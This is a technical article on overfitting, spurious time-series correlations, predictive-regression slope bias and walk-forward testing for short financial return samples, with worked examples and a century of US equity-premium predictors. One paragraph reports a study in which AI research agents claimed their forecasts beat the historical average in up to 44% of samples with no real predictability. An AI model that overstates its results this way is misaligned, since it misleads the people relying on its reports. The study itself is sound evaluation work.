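# Overfitting and spurious relationships in machine learning forecasts from short financial time series

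## Weak signals, short samples and what overfitting does to a forecast

Overfitting is the adaptation of a statistical model to accidental features of its training data. An overfitted model matches the past closely but forecasts new data badly. A spurious relationship is a statistical link that appears in a sample but has no predictive content for new data. Both problems occur wherever people fit models, and both are severe in finance, where a forecaster may have only sixty or a few hundred monthly observations and most price movement comes from unforeseen news. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because its models are flexible enough to fit patterns that exist only in the sample as well as complicated real ones. *Financial Machine Learning* (Kelly and Xiu, 2023), a survey of the field, uses the term "machine learning" for large prediction models, together with methods that restrain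 their size and algorithms that search among many candidate versions.

The usual target is the excess return, which is an asset's return minus the return on a safe short-term investment such as Treasury bills. The examples in this section concern the excess return on the whole stock market over the next month.

### Why market returns are hard to predict

Suppose an indicator reliably showed that shares would rise by 3% next month. Investors would buy now, which would raise the price and leave little of the 3% for next month. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* gives this as a good reason to believe that markets are unpredictable. Kelly and Xiu likewise expect price changes to come mainly from unanticipated news, which is noise to a forecaster. They still allow for a little predictability, because markets are not perfectly efficient and the reward that investors require for bearing risk changes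 over time. Lommers, El Harzli and Kim (2021), in *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research*, attribute the weak signal to the market mechanism itself, since traders quickly absorb new information and crowd out any inefficiency they find.

A second difficulty is that there is usually only one realisation of each financial series, and a limited one, as Lommers and colleagues point out. Someone who studies monthly stock returns has to wait a month for each new observation, whereas an engineer who wants a better image classifier can collect more photographs. Kelly and Xiu put the standard data sets at a few hundred monthly observations. Researchers can always add more candidate predictors, but that does not add observations.

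Markets also change. Traders exploit a pattern until it disappears, and new regulation or technology alters how prices form. The asset manager AQR contrasts this with image recognition, where cats do not turn into dogs once an algorithm learns to recognise them. A forecaster who responds by discarding old data has an even shorter sample.

### How forecasters measure predictability

The signal-to-noise ratio and the population R² both measure how predictable a return is. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the return's predictable part divided by the variance of its unpredictable part. The population R² is the share of total variance that a forecaster who knew the true relationship could predict. If the population R² is 1%, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/99, or about 0.0101.

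Real forecasters do not know the true relationship. They estimate it on a training window, a stretch of past data, and then forecast months that lie outside it. The out-of-sample R² scores the result:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

The benchmark is usually the historical-average forecast, which predicts that next month's return will equal the mean of past returns. An out-of-sample R² of 1% means that the model's squared errors are 1% smaller than the benchmark's, and a negative score means that they are larger. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, stress that this statistic compares two forecasts and has no lower limit, whereas the R² a regression program reports for its training data lies between 0 and 1. The score also depends on the benchmark. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in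 Return Prediction* (2025), scores for 17 industry portfolios are generally lower against the historical average than against a constant forecast of zero.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) puts the monthly out-of-sample R² of state-of-the-art machine learning models for the US market at only 1–2%. A forecast with a low R² can still look respectable by other measures. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R²…* (Zhang, 2026) shows that R² depends quadratically on directional accuracy, provided that getting the sign right is unrelated to the size of the move. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the forecast varies only in its sign, getting the direction right in 55% of months gives an R² of about 0.64%.

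Investors care more about the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. Chen and colleagues show that if an investor knows the true relationship and sizes positions according to the forecast, the average squared Sharpe ratio equals R²/(1 − R²), where R² is measured against a forecast of zero. A monthly R² of 1% therefore gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.10 a month, or 0.35 a year after multiplying by the square root of twelve. This is how Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, could find predictive power that was small but still economically meaningful.

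Researchers disagree about the size of the population R². Chen and colleagues argue that it is at least 20% a month for the US market. Their own forecasts had a negative out-of-sample R², and they reach 20% by adding back a lower bound on the error that comes from estimating a very large model on limited data. Their theory assumes independent errors with constant variance, so they first rescale each series by its recent volatility to bring it closer to that assumption. With a population R² of 20%, someone who knew the true relationship would get an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, but no model they cite comes near that on new data.

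### Noise, bias and variance

Take one future month. Call the return y, call the part of it that a fully informed forecaster would predict f, and call the forecast of a trained model f̂. The value of f̂ depends on which training sample history happened to supply. Averaged over all the samples that might have occurred, the squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance

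Noise is the variance of y around f, and no forecaster can reduce it. Bias is the distance between f and the average f̂ across possible samples, and it is large when the model is too simple to represent f. Variance is how much f̂ would vary from sample to sample. Chen and colleagues obtain the same three parts, plus an interaction term that shrinks as the sample size grows, for a broad class of methods that includes penalised regression and, approximately, wide neural networks.

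Overfitting shows up in the variance part of forecast error. A model with few adjustable coefficients is stable but may miss much of the signal. A richer model can capture more of the signal, but each estimated coefficient also fits some of the noise in the training window, and the resulting error carries into every later forecast.

### One real predictor and sixty months

The arithmetic is short enough to do in full. Measure everything in units of the variance of monthly returns, so that this variance equals 1. Let x be a predictor with mean zero and variance 1, and let the return (less its long-run mean) be

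y = 0.1x + noise

The predictable part has variance 0.1² = 0.01 and the noise has variance 0.99, so the predictor explains 1% of the variance. The relationship is real and stable, and the forecaster knows that it is linear and has only the coefficient to estimate.

The forecaster estimates the coefficient, whose true value is 0.1, by ordinary least squares on T = 60 months. The sampling variance of the estimate is the noise variance divided by the number of months, 0.99/60 = 0.0165. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.128, which is larger than the coefficient itself. The estimate will have the wrong sign in about 22% of samples.

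Next month's forecast is the estimated coefficient times x. It misses the best possible forecast by the error in the coefficient times x, and because x has variance 1 this miss has an average square of 0.0165, or 1.65% of the variance of returns. The historical average ignores x altogether and gives up the whole signal, 1%. Hence

expected out-of-sample R² ≈ 1% − 1.65% = −0.65%

Both forecasts also include an estimate of the mean return, but the error from estimating it nearly cancels when they are compared. In the general formula of Chen and colleagues, the gap between population and out-of-sample R² is at least the noise share times a quantity that is about 1/60 here. With a noise share of 0.99, the minimum gap is about 0.99/60, which is again 1.65%.

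The same regression looks good on its own training window, with an expected R² of about 2.7%, because least squares picks the coefficient that best fits those sixty months, including their chance patterns. The R² is only 1% in the population and −0.65% on new data. Clark and McCracken (2009) built statistical tests around this gap in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, because a variable can have significant predictive content in the population while estimation error in a finite sample still harms the forecasts.

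More data closes the gap slowly. The regression breaks even when the cost of estimation has fallen to the size of the signal, 0.99/T = 0.01, which gives T = 99 months. For p predictors with a joint population R², the rule is

break-even T ≈ p × (1 − R²) / R²

With 15 predictors that jointly explain 1% of the variance, a forecast needs 1,485 months of data to break even with the mean, or roughly 1,500 months (125 years) after a small correction for estimating the coefficients. The size of the joint signal matters as much as the number of predictors. If the same 15 predictors explained 15% together, the rule would require 85 months, or about 100 with the correction. Breaking even is also a modest goal. In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) derives break-even formulas for studies in the social sciences and notes that a design exactly at the threshold will beat the mean in only about half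 of samples.

Tipton's own figures are less favorable to the regression than the ones above. Her formula compares the regression with the mean of the whole sample, so only the regression is penalized for having to estimate an intercept. For one predictor, 60 observations and a population R² of 1%, it gives about −4.1%, and the break-even sample size rises from 99 observations to about 300. Comparing published break-even figures therefore requires checking which benchmark each one uses.

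She also shows that how much we can learn from a sample depends on more than the number of observations. If a few observations have extreme predictor values, the coefficients depend heavily on them. In simulations with 100 observations and 10 predictors, skewed predictors cut the efficiency of the design by a quarter on average, which raises estimation error by about a third. Her formulas assume independent observations, so they apply only approximately to monthly financial data.

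### Fifteen columns of random numbers

Now remove the signal. A researcher regresses 60 monthly returns on 15 series from a random number generator. After allowance for the mean, 59 independent pieces of variation remain in the returns, and each random series absorbs one of them on average. The expected in-sample R² is

15/59 ≈ 25%

With 59 such series, the model would fit the 60 observations perfectly. Models with more parameters than observations need a different analysis. On new data, the simple formula gives fifteen series an expected R² of −15/60, or −25%, but this understates the loss when estimating the coefficients uses up so much of the sample. Dividing instead by the 44 observations left after estimating fifteen slopes and an intercept gives −34%.

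In a sixty-month sample, a single irrelevant predictor has an average in-sample R² of 1/59, or 1.7%. The real predictor in the previous example had an R² of 2.7%. That difference is far too small to tell the two apart by in-sample fit, given how much R² varies from one sixty-month sample to the next.

### Forecasts that are too extreme

The failure of the regression with one real predictor can be partly remedied. Suppose a forecaster collects many such forecasts, each from a new sample of 60 months, and regresses the outcomes on the forecasts. The coefficient from that regression is the calibration slope, which Tipton traces to the statistician J. B. Copas in 1983. A slope of 1 means that the forecasts are on the right scale, while a slope below 1 means that outcomes move less than the forecasts do.

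A regression slope is a covariance divided by a variance. Errors in the estimated coefficient have nothing to do with next month's return, so the covariance between forecast and outcome is just the signal variance, 0.01. The variance of the forecast is larger, because the forecast contains the signal and the estimation error as well:

calibration slope = signal variance / (signal variance + estimation variance) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0165) ≈ 0.38

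When the fitted model predicts a return two percentage points above average, the return will on average be only about 0.75 points above. Multiplying each forecast's distance from the mean by 0.38 corrects this. The table compares the choices. It shows each part of the squared error as a percentage of the variance of returns and leaves out the error from estimating the mean.

| Forecast | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total | Expected R² |
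|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 99.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0% |
| Fitted regression | 99.00 | 0.00 | 1.65 | 100.65 | −0.65% |
| Regression shrunk by 0.38 | 99.00 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 99.62 | +0.38% |

Shrinkage adds some bias but greatly reduces variance, and the same sixty months now yield a useful forecast. Ridge regression does this automatically by adding a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. Tipton derives the best penalty on average as p(1 − R²)/R², the same expression as the break-even sample size. For the single predictor it equals 99, and the calibration slope can be written as T/(T + 99). At break-even the slope is one half, so a regression that forecasts only as well as the historical average still makes forecasts twice as extreme as they should be.

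The best shrinkage factor depends on the population R², which the forecaster does not know, and it is zero if the predictor is spurious. In this example there is some room for error, because any factor between 0 and about 0.75 beats the historical average in expectation. A forecaster who believed that the predictor explained 5% of the variance, and shrank accordingly, would do about as well as the historical average.

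Correlation does not reveal whether forecasts are too widely spread, because multiplying every forecast by a positive constant leaves its correlation with outcomes unchanged. Tipton gives an example from psychology, in which least squares was used to predict people's sociability from 100 measures of smartphone use. The held-out predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the outcomes but an out-of-sample R² of −0.171. They ranked people sensibly but were spread over far too wide a scale. Ridge regression on the same data reached an R² of 0.079. A forecaster who reports only correlations, or only how often the direction was right, can miss this error.

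### What "forecast bias" can mean

Writers use the word bias for several different faults, and the remedies differ.

- **A wrong average level.** If returns average 0.5% a month and the forecasts average 1%, the forecasts are half a point too high. Subtracting half a point repairs them.
- **Forecasts that are too extreme.** The average forecast can be exactly right while high forecasts are too high and low ones too low. A calibration slope below 1 shows this, and shrinkage towards the mean is the repair.
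- **A biased coefficient.** Across repeated samples, the estimated effect of a predictor may differ on average from the true effect. Persistent predictors, whose value this month is close to last month's, can cause this in regressions on returns.
- **A biased estimate of the model's own accuracy.** The in-sample R² of 2.7% for a regression whose expected R² on new data is −0.65% is an instance. The forecasts themselves might be harmless here, and the error lies in what the forecaster believes about them.

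The first two are forecast bias in the strict sense, a systematic difference between forecasts and outcomes, either on average or in situations identifiable in advance. They can occur without the third. In the worked example, the coefficient is unbiased because it averages 0.1 over many samples. The forecasts are still too extreme, because a large forecast is more likely to come from a sample in which chance raised the coefficient.

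### Where spurious relationships come from

The first source is chance, and its effect grows with the number of predictors tried. Over 60 months, one random series has an expected in-sample R² of 1.7%. A researcher who tries 100 independent random series and keeps the best will typically find a correlation with returns of about 0.35 in absolute value, or an in-sample R² of around 12%. This kind of search can happen unintentionally, as when an algorithm chooses among thousands of combinations of variables or when many researchers try different predictors on the same history.

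Persistence is a separate cause of spurious relationships. Interest rates and valuation ratios drift slowly, so decades of monthly data may contain only a handful of independent swings. Two such series can rise and fall together for years even if they are unrelated, and the usual formulas, which assume each month is independent evidence, then overstate the strength of the link.

Leakage occurs when a model uses information that was not available at the time of the forecast. For example, a model might predict January's return from an economic statistic published in March, or rescale a predictor using its average over the full sample, including later years. Unlike a chance correlation, leakage can go undetected in tests on held-out data, because those data may contain the same leaked information.

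### Training, validation and test data

The standard defence against overfitting is to test a model on data that were not used to build it. Researchers estimate the model's coefficients on training data, then use validation data to choose between versions, for example between a heavy and a light ridge penalty. They measure the accuracy of the final choice on test data. That measurement is trustworthy only as long as nobody uses it to change the model, since doing so turns the test data into validation data.

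A sample of 60 months is barely long enough to split into training, validation and test sets, so researchers often reuse the data. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into k parts, fit the model on all parts but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. When k equals the number of observations, this is called leave-one-out cross-validation, the version that Tipton analyses. On a time series, cross-validation usually trains the model on months that come after the ones it is scored on, which is one reason it can fail on dependent data.

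A walk-forward test keeps the data in time order. The researcher fits the model on an initial window, forecasts the next period, records the error, then updates the window and fits the model again. The window may expand to include all past data or roll forward at a fixed length. Backtests, which simulate a forecasting or trading rule on past data, are commonly walk-forward tests. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) uses a rolling window of 400 observations with monthly refitting, which yields 487 one-month forecasts. The paper's ordinary linear regression has a negative out-of-sample R² however many predictors it includes.

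Walk-forward testing keeps future data out of the fitting, but it doesn't supply the data needed to recognise a weak signal. A forecaster who knew the true coefficient of 0.1 would have no estimation error. Each month, their squared error would be lower than the benchmark's by 0.01 on average, but this gain would have a standard deviation of about 0.20, twenty times its mean. Over a ten-year test, they would lose to the historical average almost three times in ten. It would take about 1,600 months for the expected gain to reach two standard errors. Campbell and Thompson similarly concluded that a variable that genuinely predicts returns, with a stable coefficient, is quite likely to perform badly out of sample for an extended period.

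Hjalmarsson, in *Should We Expect Significant Out-of-Sample Results When Predicting Stock Returns*, tested this by simulation. He generated 10,000 artificial histories, each with 50 years of monthly data, in which a persistent variable did predict returns. He ran an expanding walk-forward test on each, starting halfway through the sample and using the correct form of model. In the less persistent of his two settings, the regression beat the historical mean on average only if the true slope exceeded 0.015. Estimates for actual US predictors mostly lie between 0.01 and 0.02 on the same scale. In that setting, a slope of 0.015 corresponds to a population R² of about a third of one percent. The break-even rule above gives about 290 months for that R², close to the 300 months of data available when his tests began.

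Hjalmarsson also applied a standard test of whether one forecast is more accurate than another, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a slope of 0.015, the test detected real predictability in 5.8% of histories, barely above the false-alarm rate. With the more persistent predictor, it did so in 20.5%. Doubling the record to 100 years raised the two figures to 15.3% and 69.3%. He concluded that a poor out-of-sample result is weak evidence against a predictor. He added that his simulations were generous, since no real forecaster knows the correct model or can count on it to stay the same for fifty years.

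## Unrelated series that appear to predict each other

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, and the correlation between the two annual series was 0.95. Yule (1926) used this example in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* to show how badly the standard test of a correlation can fail. By that test, the odds against a chance result were many millions to one, but Yule thought the correlation meant nothing and would vanish in a much longer record.

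The test assumes that each year's value is independent of the year before. Both series drifted downwards for decades, so the 46 annual figures in each amounted to little more than one long decline. Yule illustrated this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a complete cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1.

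Yule calculated 600 correlations for each of three kinds of unrelated artificial series, using samples of ten observations. For plain random numbers, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as theory predicts. For random walks, in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. When the steps themselves were persistent, more than a third of the correlations were above 0.9 or below −0.9.

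In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) demonstrated the problem in regression. They generated two independent random walks of 50 observations each, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about five of the 100 runs, but it did so in 76. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, it did so in 96, and the average R², adjusted for the number of predictors, was 0.59. When they used the changes in the same series instead of the levels, the test found a false relationship in 8% of runs with one predictor and 6% with five.

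### Why the t-statistic fails

A t-statistic is an estimated slope divided by its standard error, and forecasters usually treat an absolute value above about 2 as significant. In Granger and Newbold's simulations of unrelated series, the average absolute value was 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8. They calculated that a sound test would need a threshold of 11.2.

The fault lies in the standard error. If the predictor has no effect, the regression's errors are just the movements of the series on the left-hand side, and they are as persistent as that series. The usual formula treats them as independent and so overstates the evidence. An approximation by the statistician Maurice Kendall, which Granger and Newbold quote, shows by how much. If the two series have month-to-month autocorrelations φ and φ*, the correlation between them varies about as much as it would with this many independent observations:

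effective observations ≈ T × (1 − φφ*) / (1 + φφ*)

With both autocorrelations at 0.98, fifty years of monthly data are worth about 12 independent observations.

For random walks, where both autocorrelations equal 1, the formula gives zero at any sample length. The econometrician Peter Phillips proved in 1986 that more data makes the test worse in this case. The t-statistic grows in proportion to the square root of the sample length T, while the slope and the R² do not converge to zero (summarised in Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin, 2002, *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*). On that scaling, a typical t-statistic of 4.5 at 50 observations would be about 14 at 500. A longer random walk makes wider swings, so it looks like an enlarged copy of a shorter one and provides no more independent evidence, but the textbook standard error keeps shrinking.

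### Hidden persistence in returns

Stock returns seem safe from spurious correlations caused by autocorrelation. *Predicting returns with financial ratios* (Lewellen, 2004) reports an autocorrelation of only 0.03 for the monthly return on the New York Stock Exchange index from 1946 to 2000. At that value, Kendall's approximation gives an effective sample size almost equal to the actual number of observations, however persistent the predictor is.

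The reassurance depends on what the return is made of. Ferson and colleagues treat it as the sum of an expected return, which nobody observes, and unpredictable news. Suppose the expected return accounts for 10% of the variance and has an autocorrelation of 0.98. The return's own autocorrelation is then only 0.10 × 0.98, or about 0.1, which is easy to overlook. But it fades very slowly and is still about 0.08 a year later. When an analyst regresses returns on an unrelated predictor that is just as persistent, these small correlations add up. In a long sample, the true variance of the estimated slope exceeds the textbook variance by the factor

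1 + 2R²ρ² / (1 − ρ²) = 1 + 2 × 0.10 × 24.25 ≈ 5.9

where R² is the population R² and ρ the autocorrelation of both series. The textbook standard error is therefore too small by a factor of about 2.4. With a population R² of 1% it is too small by a factor of only 1.2.

Ferson and colleagues measured the effect by simulation. In each of 10,000 trials, they generated returns from a hidden, persistent expected return and gave the analyst a predictor that was independent of it. The analyst used Newey–West standard errors, a common method that allows for some autocorrelation in the regression's errors. With 824 months, an autocorrelation of 0.98 and a population R² of 10%, a valid 5% test needed a t-statistic of 3.6 instead of 1.96. With 66 months, the threshold was 2.9, so here too the larger sample was more misleading. The regression's errors showed little autocorrelation even when the bias was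 severe, so standard diagnostic checks would probably miss it.

Searching among predictors makes spurious relationships more likely, because choosing by R² tends to select the persistent ones. The table gives the t-statistic that Ferson and colleagues found necessary for a 5% test when the analyst keeps the best of several unrelated predictors. The sample is 824 months, the expected return has an autocorrelation of 0.95, and the predictors' autocorrelations centre on the same value.

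| Population R² | One predictor | Best of 10 | Best of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.98 | 2.85 | 3.81 |
| 1% | 2.11 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| 10% | 2.63 | 4.00 | 5.69 |

A search among ten predictors requires a stricter threshold when the population R² is 10% than a search among 250 predictors does when returns are unpredictable.

Ferson and colleagues then re-examined 13 predictors from nine well-known studies, including interest rates, yield spreads and the dividend yield. Of 17 t-statistics and R² values that passed the usual 5% tests, seven failed once the tests allowed for hidden persistence. If the original researchers had each picked the best of only ten candidates, chance could account for all the published regressions. The published predictors were also suspiciously persistent, with a median autocorrelation of 0.95, against 0.02 for 500 randomly chosen economic series. This comparison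 overstates the difference, because Ferson and colleagues had replaced 361 of the 500 series with their month-to-month changes, which removes most persistence.

All of this assumes a persistent expected return that explains 10% of the variance in returns. Deng (2013), in *Understanding Spurious Regression in Financial Economics*, confirmed the mechanism mathematically, but the size of the effect depends on the population R², which is disputed. If it is near the 1–2% that machine learning models achieve on new data, one predictor chosen in advance needs only a slightly higher threshold. If it is the 20% that Chen and colleagues argue for, the danger is greater than in the simulations' central case. Ferson and colleagues find no bias when expected returns are constant, even with a highly persistent predictor. A significant result is therefore still fair evidence that something predicts returns,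 but forecasters need to know whether this particular variable does, and the result is poor evidence of that.

### The bias in the slope

In those simulations the estimated slopes averaged close to zero, and only their standard errors were wrong. Valuation ratios can also bias the slopes themselves. The dividend yield, for example, is dividends divided by price, so it drops in months when prices jump. Stambaugh derived the resulting bias in *Predictive Regressions*.

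Let r be the return and x the logarithm of the dividend yield, with

r_t = α + βx_{t−1} + u_t

x_t = θ + ρx_{t−1} + v_t

Here u is the surprise in the return and v is the surprise in the yield. The covariance ratio γ is the covariance of u and v divided by the variance of v. Lewellen's estimates imply a γ of about −0.9, so a surprise that raises the yield by 1% of its level goes with a return about 0.9 percentage points lower than expected. The return surprise is then u = γv + e, where e is unrelated to the yield.

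Both equations have the same variable on the right-hand side, so least squares weights the surprises identically in each. Any error in the estimate of ρ therefore carries over to the estimate of β:

β̂ − β = γ(ρ̂ − ρ) + noise that averages zero

In a short sample ρ̂ is too low on average. Least squares measures the yield's movements around its mean in the sample, and that mean lies in the middle of wherever the yield happened to wander. The yield thus seems to return to its mean faster than it really does. The average error is roughly −(1 + 3ρ)/T, which gives

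bias in β̂ ≈ −γ(1 + 3ρ)/T

Since γ is negative, the bias is positive. With ρ = 0.98 and γ = −0.9, the numerator is 0.9 × 3.94 = 3.55. The bias is 0.059 for 60 months of data and 0.0059 for 600.

Lewellen's slope for 1946–2000, a sample of 660 months, is 0.0092 when returns are in decimals. The expected bias is more than six times this estimate in a sample of 60 months and still nearly two thirds of it in a sample of 600. Stambaugh's correction, which relies on simulation, reduces the slope to 0.0020. The simple formula would have removed less because it understates the bias when ρ is very close to 1.

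A false slope of 0.059 has a large effect on a forecast. If the yield is 10% above its average, say at 4.4% instead of 4%, the slope adds about 0.6 percentage points to next month's predicted return. Forecasts therefore tend to be too high after prices have fallen and too low after they have risen. In a simulation with 300 months and no true predictability, Lewellen found that more than 85% of the estimated slopes were positive, so a researcher who expects a positive slope on economic grounds will usually find one.

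The bias remains when predicting returns over longer periods. *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) extends Stambaugh's formula to returns over several months. With the same inputs and 600 months of data, the bias is about 0.067 for one-year returns and 0.28 for five-year returns. Researchers often use overlapping periods, such as January to January and then February to February, to get more observations. Boudoukh and colleagues show that this makes the bias somewhat larger than separate periods would. Correcting for the bias removed most of the evidence that the valuation ratios they studied could predict long-horizon returns.

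### How flexible models learn the date

The value of a slow-moving variable almost identifies the calendar date. For example, a short-term interest rate might drift down from 8% to 3% over ten years. A decision tree, which divides a predictor's range into intervals and forecasts the average outcome in each, might separate rates above 7.5% from the rest. In that sample, the rule selects the first year. A neural network can do the same with a smooth curve.

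Suppose the tree splits the interest rate into ten intervals, and each happens to cover one calendar year. If monthly returns are pure noise, the ten yearly averages will still differ by chance, and the expected in-sample R² is about 7.6%. A shuffled predictor with no persistence would give the same expected R². If returns instead contain a hidden expected return with an autocorrelation of 0.98 and a population R² of 10%, the years also differ for a real reason unrelated to interest rates, and the expected in-sample R² rises to about 11.5%. The fitted tree then links high returns to whatever interest rates prevailed in the good years.

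If the rate returns to 7.5% decades later, the tree will forecast a repeat of that first year. Its out-of-sample R² in such periods is about −10%. In the month just after training, the expected loss is less than 1%, because the rate has hardly moved, so the tree forecasts the average of the past twelve months, and the hidden expected return has hardly changed either. A short test right after the training window can therefore make the model look almost harmless. Cross-validation with randomly chosen months is even more misleading, because it puts neighbouring months from the same era in both the training and the test data.

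Phillips (1998), in *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions*, proved that combinations of random walks, in their continuous-time form, can approximate any continuous path. A model with enough unrelated drifting inputs can therefore fit the history of almost anything that moves slowly, including a hidden expected return.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four AI agents 700 months of simulated returns and eight candidate predictors, some of them highly persistent. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, two GPT-6.1 models and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Each could try different models before judging whether its forecast would beat the historical average. In 110 samples with no predictability, the agents reported that it would in 16% to 44% of cases. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors,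 falsely found predictability in 8%. Thirty of the samples contained an extra-persistent decoy, but the agents did about as badly without it. The experiment shows that agents accept too little evidence when they set their own standard, but not how much of their error came from persistence.

### What the remedies cost

The oldest remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous month. Granger and Newbold recommended it for highly autocorrelated series, though not as a universal rule. They cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending for 1947–1962. The adjusted R² was 0.99 when the regression used levels and −0.03 when it used annual changes.

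Differencing a predictor can remove most of its power to forecast returns. If the expected return depends on the level of the dividend yield, the latest monthly change in the yield contains little information about the expected return. For a predictor with autocorrelation ρ, the change keeps only a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the level's explanatory power. At ρ = 0.98 that share is 1%, so a predictor whose level explains 1% of the variance of returns explains only 0.01% after differencing. A twelve-month change keeps about 11%. Differencing works well when the level contains no information about returns, but the forecaster does not know whether that is the case.

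Bias correction keeps the predictor in levels. The forecaster can subtract the estimated bias from the slope or use a specialized estimator, such as the one Amihud and Hurvich (2002) developed in *Predictive Regressions*. Either method addresses the average error but leaves most of the sampling noise. In Lewellen's full sample, the corrected slope is 0.0020 with a standard error of 0.0067. Even with fifty-five years of data, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from a slope several times as large.

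Lewellen argues that this correction often removes too much. The bias arises because the estimated autocorrelation, ρ̂, is lower than the true value, ρ. In his data ρ̂ is 0.997, and ρ must be below 1 unless the ratio of prices to dividends can drift without limit, so ρ̂ can be too low by at most 0.003. On that reasoning the corrected slope is at least 0.0066, with a t-statistic of 4.7. For 1973–2000 the two corrections give slopes of opposite sign, −0.0075 with Stambaugh's and +0.0064 with Lewellen's. Lewellen's method gets more from the same data by assuming that ρ is below 1, and it helps only when ρ̂ is very close to 1. Neither correction settles whether valuation ratios would have helped a forecaster in real time, which the next section covers.

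Hidden persistence in returns calls for a stricter test because the problem lies in the standard error. Allowing for autocorrelation over more months is unreliable in small samples. When Ferson and colleagues let their simulated analyst do this with 66 observations, the standard errors became so erratic that the required t-statistic rose from 2.9 to 4.8. Raising the threshold is safer, but it discards real predictors. If the t-statistic has the usual normal distribution, a predictor that explains 1% of the variance over 824 months has about an 82% chance of exceeding 1.96 but only a 24% chance of exceeding 3.6. Liu saw a similar trade-off after telling the three commercial agents to report success only if they could reject "no predictability" at the 5% level, counting every model they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3%, but detection of a real predictor with a population R²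 of 1% also fell, from 74% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 59% to 6% for one of the GPT-6.1 models.

Trees and neural networks have no single slope to correct. A forecaster can keep them from inferring the date from a predictor's level by giving them its deviation from its recent average, though this has much the same drawback as differencing. The forecaster can also scramble blocks of a predictor's history to see whether the forecasts depend on it. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) proposes running the whole procedure, from preparing the variables to choosing the model, on synthetic data with no predictability. The procedure fails if it still finds profitable forecasts there. But these synthetic markets have a constant expected return of zero, and persistent predictors cause no extra false alarms when the expected return is constant. To catch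 the problem, the forecaster would also have to simulate returns with a slowly moving expected return and give the model only predictors unrelated to that expected return.

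## A century of predictors for the US stock market

Most research on forecasting the stock market uses the historical record of the US equity premium, which is the return on the S&P 500 index (dividends included) minus the interest rate on Treasury bills. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, combined this record with the predictors from earlier studies and put the data online. Their monthly data start in 1927 and their annual data in 1872. The 12,000-feature model in the next section uses the same data.

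From 1927 to 2005 the equity premium averaged 6.04% a year, with a standard deviation of 19.17%. Over 79 years, that standard deviation implies a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points for the average. The historical-average forecast, which every predictor has to beat, is therefore a rough estimate too.

### The usual predictors

| Predictor | What it measures | Month-to-month autocorrelation |
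|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | Past year's dividends relative to the index price | 0.993 |
| Earnings–price ratio | Past year's earnings relative to the index price | 0.988 |
| Book-to-market ratio | Accounting value relative to market value, for the Dow Jones companies | 0.984 |
| Treasury-bill rate | Short-term interest rate | 0.992 |
| Long-term yield | Yield on long-term government bonds | 0.996 |
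| Term spread | Long-term yield minus Treasury-bill rate | 0.957 |
| Default yield spread | Yield on lower-rated minus top-rated corporate bonds | 0.976 |
| Inflation | Change in consumer prices | 0.551 |
| Net equity expansion | Past year's net share issues relative to market value | 0.968 |
| Stock variance | Sum of squared daily returns | 0.601 |

The valuation ratios come from value investors' old belief that low prices relative to dividends or earnings lead to high returns later. Issuance might predict returns because companies may sell shares when they think the price is high. Welch and Goyal also tested the share of equity in companies' new financing, business investment relative to the capital stock, and a variable called cay, which compares consumption with wealth and income. Most of the predictors change little from one month to the next, and the valuation ratios are also subject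 to the slope bias described in the previous section.

### How they did against the historical average

Welch and Goyal ran a walk-forward regression of the premium on each predictor's previous value, usually starting the forecasts 20 years after the predictor's data began. Their R² figures include a small penalty for the number of coefficients.

In the monthly tests, 3 of 18 predictors had a positive out-of-sample R²: the term spread (0.22%), the equity share of new financing (0.14%) and inflation (0.01%). Of the 17 predictors in the annual tests, only the equity share did (2.04%). Goyal and Welch (2004) had found in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, the working paper that preceded the article, that no variable would have helped a real-world investor.

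Larger models did much worse. A "kitchen sink" regression on nearly all the variables had an in-sample R² of 13.81% for annual data and an out-of-sample R² of −139.03%. Its typical error was about six percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average forecast. Its first forecast used more than a dozen predictors fitted to only about 20 annual observations. Welch and Goyal also tried choosing, each year, whichever combination of variables had forecast best so far, which gave an out-of-sample R² of −22.50%.

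The best score in the annual tests came from leakage. The economists Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson built the predictor cay from a relationship between consumption, wealth and income that they estimated on the full sample. This version had an out-of-sample R² of 16.78%. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the relationship each year using only past data, the R² fell to −4.33%.

### What happened after the mid-1970s

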